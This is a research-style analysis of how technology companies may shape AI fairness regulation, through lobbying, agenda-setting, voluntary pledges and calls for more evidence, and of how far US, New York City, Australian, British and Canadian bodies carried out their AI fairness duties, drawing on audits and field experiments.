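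### Lobbying as free expertise

In 2006 the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists spend most of their effort on politicians who already agree with them. These politicians have small staffs and too many subjects to cover, so lobbyists give them research, draft text and tactical advice, which works like a subsidy for the causes they share. The help doesn't change the politicians' opinions, but it lets them get more done on those causes.

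A fairness rule could therefore fail even if nobody opposes it. A legislator might want both faster government purchasing of AI and compulsory bias tests, but have only one adviser. If a trade association gives her a finished bill on purchasing and nobody gives her one on bias, she might introduce the purchasing bill and plan to return to bias tests later. Industry would then have changed the outcome without asking her to drop anything, so a search of its lobbying papers for requests to remove fairness rules would find none.

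This kind of help is especially valuable on AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which are "not disinterested". Wei and colleagues heard that companies also pay for posts in government that would otherwise have no funding. A former congressional staffer told them that technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because company-funded experts protect companies, or because people who understand AI can see which rules would not work.

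*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports a field experiment in a southern American state that provides evidence that briefings affect legislators. Working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills. He then met about 75 legislators and briefed each of them on four of the bills, chosen at random. Because the choice was random, a legislator's prior interest in a bill could not explain a difference in support. The Niskanen Center's interview with him, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, presents the results as an "optimistic account of lawmakers". However, the legislators may have trusted a caucus more than they would a company, so lobbyists might have less success with the same briefings.

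If companies' main contribution were expertise, one might expect to find it in their written comments to government. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources they cited. They then compared comments of equal length:

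| Type of commenter | Citations compared with businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little evidence that companies capture regulators by supplying more information than anyone else.

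Citations are an imperfect measure of expertise. An engineer can explain how to test a model for bias without citing anything, and a company may save its most useful information for a private meeting. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, which Tran and colleagues interpret as a possible division of labour between the two.

Good evidence doesn't guarantee influence either. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments that they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, because doing so helps them defend their rules in court.

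### Races, innovation and the choice of subject

Officials have time for only a few problems, so a lobbyist who influences which ones they discuss may not need to win an argument about any of them. This channel is called agenda-setting, and experts named it in more of Wei and colleagues' interviews than any other. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics. An official who accepts that view might check whether an image generator draws enough female surgeons and never ask about a model that flags benefit claims.

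The researcher also thought that attention to chatbots and image generators let other uses of AI, such as policing and surveillance, go unnoticed. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know more about them than anyone in government. Campaigners can explain what it is like to be refused a benefit by mistake, but that experience carries little weight in a debate about model architecture.

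Two especially common framings of AI policy present AI as a race with China and regulation as the enemy of innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the race framing has encouraged deregulation at home, and cites examples from both American parties. At one Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

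These quotations show how widely politicians see AI as a race between countries, but not that they learned this view from companies. Senators have their own reasons to worry about a military rival. In his farewell address, President Biden also insisted that America must lead on AI, although his administration had required agencies to test for discrimination. A politician can therefore see AI as a race and still support fairness rules.

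There is direct evidence of a corporate plan to use the innovation frame. SOMO describes a leaked Google memo that proposed to "reset the political narrative" about two EU laws on online platforms, with help from academics and think tanks. Before the EU published its proposals, a think tank report funded by Google predicted that they would cost 2 million jobs and €85 billion in output. A former chief competition economist at the Commission quickly disputed the figures. The EU adopted both laws in 2022, but the campaign may have won some concessions, as the EU dropped a full ban on advertising based on tracking people.

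Similar arguments now appear throughout the debate on AI. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched news articles for methods of influence and found 249 instances. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* explains that the articles were published around large global AI events, when executives and ministers are most likely to make such claims. The count is therefore better evidence of what they say in public than of what persuades an official in an ordinary week.

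A field experiment on American state legislators tested whether such frames attract more attention than others. Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe it in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators, randomly assigning each one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the growing competition between America and China or the arrest of Robert Williams, whom facial recognition had wrongly identified. Others gave neutral facts, and a control group received only basic information about the think tank. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the material, signed up for a webinar or attended one. They had registered their plan in advance, according to their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*.

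Legislators were 30 per cent more likely to engage with a story than with the control message, and neutral facts worked about as well as stories. Legislators in both parties showed as much interest in social and ethical messages as in economic and geopolitical ones.

That result casts doubt on the idea that officials ignored fairness because the race story is more gripping. At least in 2021, a story about a wrongful arrest worked just as well. The experiment isolates the effect of the message, but it measured clicks rather than votes and tested only a single email from a neutral sender. A company can repeat its message for years, in person and through many different organisations, and researchers can't randomly assign legislators to that kind of lobbying.

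It also challenges the theory of lobbying as free expertise. Legislatures with many staff engaged much more than those with few, although the theory implies that those with few staff should have the most use for outside help. However, legislators in states without an AI law were more likely to respond than those in states with one, so inexperience may create demand for help even if a lack of staff does not.

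Outside the experiment, economic arguments may have an advantage. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found that public discussion of AI in the United States influenced what policymakers paid attention to only when it concerned AI's economic side. Legislators who click on a story about a wrongful arrest may therefore still not follow the public's lead on ethics.

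Framing can also change what voters want. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies to adopt AI. Companies selling AI would want both effects, though messages about fairness might work differently.

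People can also find an argument persuasive and still reject its conclusion. In a survey reported in the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), participants were receptive to the claim that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation that the survey covered.

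### Shared outlooks and future jobs

Officials may adopt an industry's worldview without hearing an argument for any particular policy. Researchers call this *cultural capture*. An employee of a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another expert described executives who dismiss outside critics as old and out of date and claim that the people who build AI understand it well enough not to be afraid. Counting only builders as experts would exclude sociologists who study discrimination and claimants who have suffered it.

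Universities may pass on the same outlook. Academics often depend on companies for funding and computing power, and officials depend on academics for independent advice. At a leading conference on fairness in AI, one interviewee asked a group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had. The affiliation had evidently not silenced them. A former congressional staffer thought companies mostly support academics who already hold views that suit them, which makes those views more prominent without changing anyone's mind.

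The prospect of a job in industry is a more concrete incentive. An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to offend it, even if the company never mentions a job. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much this mattered in early 2024, and two did not yet consider it a major issue. One expected that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. But that demand would also give officials a reason to write rules, perhaps complicated ones that companies need help to understand.

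Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been critical of the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have benefited the company. His case shows that a former official's position can change with a new job, but not that he favoured companies while in government. To test for such favouritism, researchers could compare the earlier decisions of officials who later joined AI companies with those of colleagues who did not.

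Cultural capture is the hardest of these mechanisms to test, because an official who has absorbed a company's outlook looks like one who agrees with it for good reasons. None of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some regulators did with banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Political party could also explain officials' choices. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023 and found that support for regulating AI had risen, but that Republicans remained less supportive, particularly of policies on fairness. The Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* reports research on state laws in which party control and legislative capacity shaped whether states adopted consumer protection or economic development policies on AI.

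### Calls for more evidence

A company that cannot defeat a rule may be able to postpone it by asking for proof that the rule is necessary. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe this tactic in earlier debates on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each, industries emphasised scientific doubt and argued that it was too early to act. Casper and colleagues blank out the subjects of a 1965 statement on tobacco, a 1990 paper on climate and a 2024 letter against a Californian AI bill, and challenge readers to tell them apart.

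Their example on fairness comes from Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford research centre, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" and said there had not been "massive evidence" of such discrimination. But such evidence rarely emerges unless someone is required to look for it. The British welfare department's figures on its fraud model became public only after a charity's information request and pressure from Parliament. When the American government stopped requiring agencies to compare results across groups, it reduced the evidence available to test Helberg's claim.

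Casper and colleagues therefore argue that governments should begin with rules that produce information, and they list 15 goals for such rules. People who call for evidence before regulation often treat these rules and bans alike. Banning a hiring tool before anyone has shown that it discriminates might be a serious mistake, but requiring its maker to test it and publish the results would help establish whether a ban is justified.

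Casper and colleagues also found a conflict of interest in a prominent article that called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of its 17 authors had industry affiliations that the article did not list, including an AI research executive at Meta and several company founders. A note added later said that some authors had other affiliations, but still did not list them. The criticism of the disclosure is fair, though the other 12 authors may have made the same argument for purely academic reasons. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one camp.

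Motive is hard to infer because honest and self-interested calls for evidence have the same effect on the timetable. Australia's independent Productivity Commission recommended pausing the country's plans for mandatory guardrails, and a technology company could have asked for the same pause. A better clue is whether the person who wants evidence also supports collecting it. If a company demands proof of discrimination but opposes any duty to test for it, its own position makes that proof almost impossible for critics to obtain.

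Tran and colleagues see a similar inconsistency in how few citations business comments contain, and suggest that industry may be calling for evidence-based policy to delay regulation. But they did not check whether the businesses that cited little were the ones that called for more evidence.

### The EU expert group and its red lines

The dispute over the European Commission's expert group on AI, which met from 2018, is mainly about who sets the agenda. Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who later called the group's work ethics-washing, was assigned to draft its "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He worked on them for months with Urs Bergmann, a machine learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens' behaviour.

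Metzinger said that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, gently asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives and other members who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing the term "red lines". The guidelines published in April 2019 discussed "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger said the group had deleted three of the red lines and weakened the rest. He was not proud of the compromise, but considered the guidelines the best in the world at the time.

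According to SOMO, another member, the digital rights organisation Access Now, supported his view of the group's balance, saying that industry dominated it. SOMO also reports that nine of the members representing academia and civil society had funding ties to large technology companies. Neither point confirms what happened in the meetings. Industry members may have wanted to protect their business, or they may have thought that a document meant to encourage good AI should not read like a list of prohibitions.

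Later events complicate Metzinger's account. In June 2019 the same group, with much the same members, published policy recommendations that included a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The AI Act of 2024 prohibited social scoring, although it does not cover military weapons. If industry kept the red line on scoring out of the guidelines, it delayed the group's call for a ban by less than three months and the legal ban by about five years at most.

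SOMO believes the group had a more lasting effect on the form of the law. In its view, industry's dominance led the Commission to regulate AI as a product, with standards bodies working out the details, instead of starting from people's rights. Companies often dominate those bodies, which meet in private. But the EU usually regulated goods through product safety rules, and officials might have chosen that approach anyway.

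*Talking Past Each Other?* (Evers, 2024) compares how the European Commission, Google and Microsoft wrote about ethical AI between 2017 and mid-2023. While nothing was binding, they used similar words and shared most of the same assumptions. Their disagreements came into the open once the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. This suggests that companies could easily accept the word "fairness" as long as it had no legal force. The study is small, with one researcher choosing and interpreting documents from two companies, and Evers accepts that she cannot prove the proposal caused the change.

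### Voluntary pledges that forestall law

Companies can also make a law seem unnecessary by promising to behave well. Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled this as a contest between companies, activists and a regulator. When the regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to avoid stricter public rules. This saves the government administrative costs but delays regulation. In the model, companies benefit and activists lose.

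In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the idea in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked participants about their support for strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a promise of voluntary action by companies and asked again. The promise could be deep (containers with 70 per cent recycled content) or shallow (30 per cent), and all or only half of the companies in the industry would join. Even modest promises reduced support for strict rules in all three groups.

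In a summary for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) reports simulations of how often supporters of strict regulation would come out on top:

| Voluntary action by companies | Supporters of regulation dominate |
|---|---|
| None | 68% of cases |
| Whole industry, shallow promise | 16% |
| Whole industry, deep promise | 4% |

Whether every company joined mattered more than what the companies promised. Promises by half the industry made little difference. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective" and that outside bodies should therefore check what companies actually do.

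The experiments isolate the effect of a promise because the same people answered before and after hearing about it. But they heard only a short description, and no activist told them that 30 per cent was too little. In real politics, critics would attack a weak promise, and companies might break it. The experiments also concerned plastic and pollution, which people can picture more easily than a biased algorithm. A pledge on AI fairness could be more effective, because the public cannot easily check whether companies keep it.

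Other experiments found the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which a company's announcement of better practices could increase support for a law requiring them, depending on people's political views. The announcement may alert people to a problem. The two findings are compatible, because one company's reform can show that companies can afford to follow a rule, while a promise by the whole industry suggests that the rule is unnecessary.

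The best-known AI pledges are those that companies made to the White House starting in 2023. Sixteen companies eventually signed, including most of the leading American developers, so the pledges had the breadth that Malhotra and colleagues found most persuasive. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company on its public record up to the end of 2024. It warns that a pledge can create an illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. A think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation.

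But the pledges did not prevent government action at first. Biden signed his AI order in October 2023, about three months after the first companies signed the pledges, and his budget office later required agencies to test for discrimination. Congress passed no general AI law, but it had not been close to passing one before the pledges either.

Surveys suggest how pledges might affect voters. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of strong regulation, but the link was no longer significant once the analysis included how risky they thought AI was. Trust may therefore reduce the demand for rules by making AI seem less dangerous. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, it can't rule out the reverse, that people who already considered AI safe were more inclined to trust the companies.

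Responses to self-regulation also vary by country. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment that asked people in seven countries to judge hypothetical AI policies whose features varied at random. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. The experiment did not test whether a company's promise reduces support for a law, but such a promise might meet less resistance where people already accept self-regulation.

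Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43.3 per cent of US adults thought rules proposed by AI companies were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while only 9.1 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 32.8 per cent were unsure. A government's promise might reassure those people more than a company's would, and it could also reduce demand for a law. Voters who hear that regulators already follow a fairness principle may not ask whether anyone has to apply it.

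## Whether governments carry out their fairness commitments

Audits of government AI policy usually check whether a public body published a document or filled in a form, and few check whether its AI treats people fairly. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence of fairness, and a low rate may only mean that officials did the work without publishing it. But audits can show how often a promise led to any action, which is impossible to tell from the policy texts alone.

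### How US agencies carried out their first AI orders

Well before Biden's 2023 order, American agencies had AI duties under two executive orders, one on American leadership in AI and one on trustworthy AI in government, and under the AI in Government Act of 2020. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, split the three texts into 45 requirements and in late 2022 searched for public evidence that agencies had met each one. They could verify that agencies had carried out 11. Agencies had missed the deadline for seven, and for more than half, the public record did not show whether they had complied.

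One of the missed deadlines was for guidance that covered discriminatory effects and bias, which the 2020 act required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue by October 2021. OMB issued its memo, M-24-10, in March 2024, about 29 months late. Biden was president throughout the delay and supported the aim, so hostility to fairness is an unlikely explanation.

Lawrence and colleagues also checked two publication requirements. One required agencies with power to regulate AI to post a plan for doing so, and only five of the 41 agencies it probably covered had posted one. Any plan on the official template counted, including the energy department's, which had "None" in every section. The health department's plan listed 11 relevant laws and four planned regulations.

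The other duty was to publish a yearly inventory of AI uses. Of 220 agencies, 168 had not done so, but many of those may have had no AI to report. Lawrence and colleagues therefore looked at 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using AI, and 23 (47 per cent) had no inventory. The published inventories had gaps. Customs and Border Protection left out a facial recognition system that has its own public website. GAO, Congress's auditor, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories.

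After Lawrence and colleagues released their findings in December 2022, eight agencies published an inventory or a statement that they had nothing to list, which suggests that some of them had needed only prompting.

### High-impact AI after the April 2026 deadline

OMB's 2025 memo, M-25-21, gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The main evidence is the government's inventory for 2025, in which 41 agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI and labelled 445 of them high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted what agencies had entered for all 445:

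| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Way to appeal | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

An agency's own statement counted as compliance, and nobody checked it. A blank field doesn't prove that a safeguard was missing. The 445 systems also include some still in development or on trial, which do not yet have to meet every requirement, so the figure of 16 appeal processes for 445 systems looks worse than it is. But an agency could fill in every field without comparing results across demographic groups, because OMB had dropped that requirement.

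Many agencies were still unprepared in early 2026. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that the FBI had not finished impact assessments for any of its nine high-impact systems.

The deadline had some effect. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact AI than any other agency, had filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed systems. The labor department said it had paused or discontinued every system that fell short. NASA also said it had complied, although its inventory listed the independent review of its one high-impact system as unfinished. The departments of justice, homeland security, health, commerce and transportation had posted no update.

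Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on largely the same safeguards since March 2024. That gave them two years, a fairly long time to write down how someone can appeal.

### Systems that agencies relabelled or withdrew

An agency can also escape the safeguards by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 systems across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had labelled risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine that the justice department uses in law enforcement. Agencies added the label to eight others. For more than half of the systems that lost the label, agencies said the reason was that the AI did not form "the principal basis" for a decision.

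The test for high-impact AI is hard to apply. An officer may have the final say over a benefit claim and still follow the software's score almost every time. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the 2024 memo, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. She thought the wording confused some officials and gave others a loophole. Agencies presumed that a further 110 systems were high-impact, then decided they were not.

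Some downgrades look reasonable, such as the energy department's relabelling of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant that few people would expect to decide anyone's rights. Others are harder to assess because the agencies removed the evidence. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking app for travellers in July, gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had already entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified a number-plate reader as a pilot and also deleted the safeguard fields for it.

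In the same update, ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. It also retired a tool for screening job applicants' CVs that it had introduced only in January. These are the most consequential withdrawals in the inventories, but it is unclear whether the safeguards caused them. The Department of Homeland Security did not answer FedScoop's questions, and a Brookings researcher guessed that the score hadn't worked as ICE intended. The labor department's statement is better evidence that the memo led an agency to stop using AI, because the department linked its decision to the federal standards, though it named no system.

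### New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to testing fairness itself. Since July 2023, an employer that relies on certain automated tools to hire or promote people has had to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and gender. If a tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75.

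For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 per cent). A document counted as long as a student could find it.

Not all of those 95 per cent of employers necessarily broke the law. Some use no such tools, and others had decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The law applies mainly when an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. That company might give the score 40 per cent of the weight and two interviews 30 per cent each, while the other gives the score 30 per cent and one of the interviews 40 per cent. Applicants cannot see these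 weights. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, because outsiders can confirm that an employer complied but cannot confirm that it failed to comply.

The published audits are not a fair sample either. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. The tools may be that good, but an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to hide it, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the fines, which run from $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year by the study's estimate. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to do anything when an audit finds a disparity. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

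The city's enforcement made things worse, and in December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors re-examined 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, while the city's consumer protection department had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). This is stronger evidence than the students' search, because two public bodies looked at the same companies and reached very different results. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little proactive enforcement and has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

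The law has created a market for auditors and made public some figures that nobody had before. But *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to detect.

### Australia's AI transparency statements

Since February 2025, most Australian federal agencies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI and what safeguards they apply. Two groups of researchers checked, and their results differ from the government's:

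| Who counted | Statements | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy | 92 from agencies it considers bound | None |
| Weatherall and colleagues | 110, some of them voluntary | 30 from bodies that may be bound |
| Pan and colleagues | 101 | 72 |

Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, began searching in August 2025 and found no public list of the agencies that had to comply. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, started with the official directory, removed defence and intelligence bodies, and searched the websites of the remaining 173 in November 2025. They found that 58 per cent complied, while the government put compliance at 100 per cent. Johnson (2026), in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*, notes that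 the Digital Transformation Agency considers some of the apparently non-compliant bodies to be outside the policy's scope.

Pan and colleagues counted any page with the right title on an agency's own website as a statement. They then sorted every sentence in the 101 statements by topic. All the statements mentioned compliance with regulations, 92 per cent described some form of monitoring, and 74 per cent covered effects on the public. The ten topics did not include bias or discrimination, so the study cannot show how many agencies test for either.

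Weatherall and colleagues found that 19 of the 110 statements they examined merely repeated or paraphrased the government's instructions. Seven agencies that use AI did not mention human oversight. Pan and colleagues found that statements promising that a human makes the final decision rarely explain how, for instance by giving the share of cases in which a person overrules the machine.

Pan and colleagues also had a language model score the statements on four rules from the government's style guide. All 101 passed the rule on inclusive language, but none passed the rule on simple words. The model was strict, flagging even "assess" and "engage", and other government documents did only slightly better. Still, a claimant who wants to know whether software affects her payments would learn little from most of these statements, even though their language is inclusive.

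The most serious gap is in what counts as AI, because agencies leave out systems that follow fixed rules instead of drawing inferences from data. Robodebt, which raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of Australian welfare recipients by averaging their yearly income, was such a system, so a transparency statement would not have had to mention it. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt raised this way was unlawful, and later repaid the money.

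Australia's information commissioner reviewed automated decisions more broadly, examining 23 agencies whose governing laws let them automate decisions. For 74 per cent of them, public information did not show whether they did so (IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*). Some of those agencies may never have used the power.

### Public records in Britain and Canada

Since February 2024, British government policy, though not law, has required central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. By January 2025 the central website held only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. No public list showed how many tools departments were using, so the share with published records can't be calculated.

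A record also may not reveal unfairness. The Department for Work and Pensions has published one for its benefit advances model, but the model's disparities emerged only through a freedom of information request. In at least one British case, legal pressure has achieved more than disclosure. The Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality in August 2020, after campaigners challenged it in court.

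Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment, with stricter requirements for more serious decisions. According to The Logic's *Let us review the federal rules on AI less often, reviewers plead*, a tool that processes light bulb rebates might need hardly any scrutiny, while one that helps decide on parole would need a lot.

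The directive also required the government to review its own rules every six months, and officials eventually asked to do so less often. *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’* (Reevely, 2021) describes an internal draft of one review, in which reviewers warned that the rules covered too little. The government hadn't published the draft, and a journalist obtained it through an access-to-information request. As in New York, counting the published assessments would not give a compliance rate, because a missing one might mean that a department broke the rules or that its system fell outside them.

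### Why duties fail

Discretion over who is covered causes trouble in almost every case. New York employers decide how much weight to give a score, American agencies decide whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, and Australian agencies leave out rule-based systems. In each, the body that would have to carry out the duty has a large say in whether it applies. Someone has to make the first judgment, and an agency knows its own systems best, but outsiders seldom see the reasons. The Department of Homeland Security did explain why it downgraded one system, a visa database, so critics could debate the decision.

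Penalties improve compliance less than one might expect. New York has fines, but its enforcement depends on complaints, and few rejected applicants know that a tool scored them. Australia has no penalty, and Weatherall and colleagues add that its courts are reluctant to give anyone a remedy when an agency breaches a policy instead of a statute. Yet most Australian agencies published a statement, perhaps because a typical one is only about 500 words long. An independent bias audit, by contrast, costs money and may produce evidence for a lawsuit. Organizations seem to comply more readily when a duty takes little money or effort and carries little risk for them, so a high compliance rate may reflect an easy duty more than a commitment to fairness.

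Officials responsible for AI commitments also need staff to carry them out. American agencies have chief AI officers, but Brookings found that since the start of 2025 the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. It may also have lost many recently hired specialists over that period, since new employees are easier to dismiss. Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) also blames limited resources, as well as unclear requirements and ideological pressure. Johnson reports that Australia spent almost A$200,000 looking for experts for an AI advisory body and scrapped the body within months.

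Missing public records make every other weakness harder to detect. New York City never collected its bias audits in one place. It also relies on its own agencies to report which AI they use, which the state comptroller criticised in another audit (Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026)). Australia has since fixed part of its problem. Weatherall and colleagues recommended a central list of statements in February 2026, and by late March the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI transparency statements* provided one. The American inventory is the most useful of these records because outsiders can compare versions and notice when an agency deletes a safeguard.

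### Are empty commitments the ones governments delete?

The audits allow a rough test of the idea that empty commitments are easier to delete:

| Commitment | How far bodies carried it out | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US inventories of AI uses (2020) | 47% of known AI users had none in late 2022 | Congress made them a legal duty |
| US comparisons between groups (2024) | Many systems had extensions | OMB deleted them in 2025 |
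| US impact assessments (2024) | The same extensions | OMB kept them in 2025 |
| New York City's bias audits (2023) | 5% of employers posted one | Still in force |
| Australian transparency statements (2025) | 58% by the researchers' count | Renewed in December 2025 |
| British institute's tests for bias (2023) | No public figure | Deleted in 2025 |

The second and third rows are the most informative, because both duties were in M-24-10 and had the same deadline. ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) reports that 206 risky systems received extensions of up to a year, and calls this 91 per cent non-compliance. That label is too harsh, since the memo allowed extensions, and the share falls to 59 per cent on Brookings' higher count of risky systems. By both counts, agencies had barely started on either duty when OMB deleted one and kept the other. The Trump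 administration's opposition to equity policies can explain that choice, whereas poor compliance cannot, because it affected both duties.

The first row contradicts the hypothesis. When a duty was badly neglected, Congress responded by writing it into law. New York has also kept its audit requirement despite a dismal record, although repealing it would require the city council to vote openly for less scrutiny of hiring discrimination.

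An opposite hypothesis, that governments delete or postpone duties that are about to start working, fits some cases at least as well. There is little reason to lobby against a duty that constrains nobody. OMB dropped the group comparisons some months before the longest extensions ran out. Colorado's legislators delayed their law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect, and the EU did the same with its duties for high-risk AI.

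Six cases from three countries cannot settle the question, especially since researchers mostly audit duties that still exist. A proper test would take every fairness commitment that a group of governments made in, say, 2019 to 2023, measure compliance with each before anyone proposed deleting it, and then record which were later deleted.

### Neglect, incapacity or ethics-washing

An audit does not show why an agency left the field for an impact assessment blank. The agency may have forgotten it, may have no one who knows how to do an assessment, or may have announced its safeguards to quiet critics and never intended to apply them.

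How an agency reacts to pressure can suggest why it hadn't complied. If it complies soon after a reminder, it was probably able to all along. Eight American agencies fit this pattern, publishing after Lawrence and colleagues released their study. This points to neglect, though an agency that was only pretending might also give in once someone noticed. If an agency complies when it gets more staff, incapacity is the better explanation. Lawrence and colleagues favour incapacity, combined with vague instructions, for most of the failures they found, but they don't rule out other motives. For instance, Trump signed the order on trustworthy AI after losing the 2020 election, and officials may have expected the next president to drop it.

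A lack of capacity explains recent American failures less well. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the fields for 90 systems, while Homeland Security, with about a quarter as many high-impact systems in all, was more than three months late. A partial government shutdown was limiting Homeland Security's work when the deadline passed, which partly excuses the delay. But a lack of staff cannot explain why Customs and Border Protection erased answers it had already written. The agency may have wanted to avoid scrutiny, or an official may have assumed that a downgraded system no longer needed the answers.

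None of this establishes ethics-washing, because that would require evidence of motive. The Australian policy comes closest to suggesting it, because its stated purpose is to build public trust and it imposes no consequences on agencies that ignore it. But one would also expect this combination from officials who sincerely hoped that light guidance would work.

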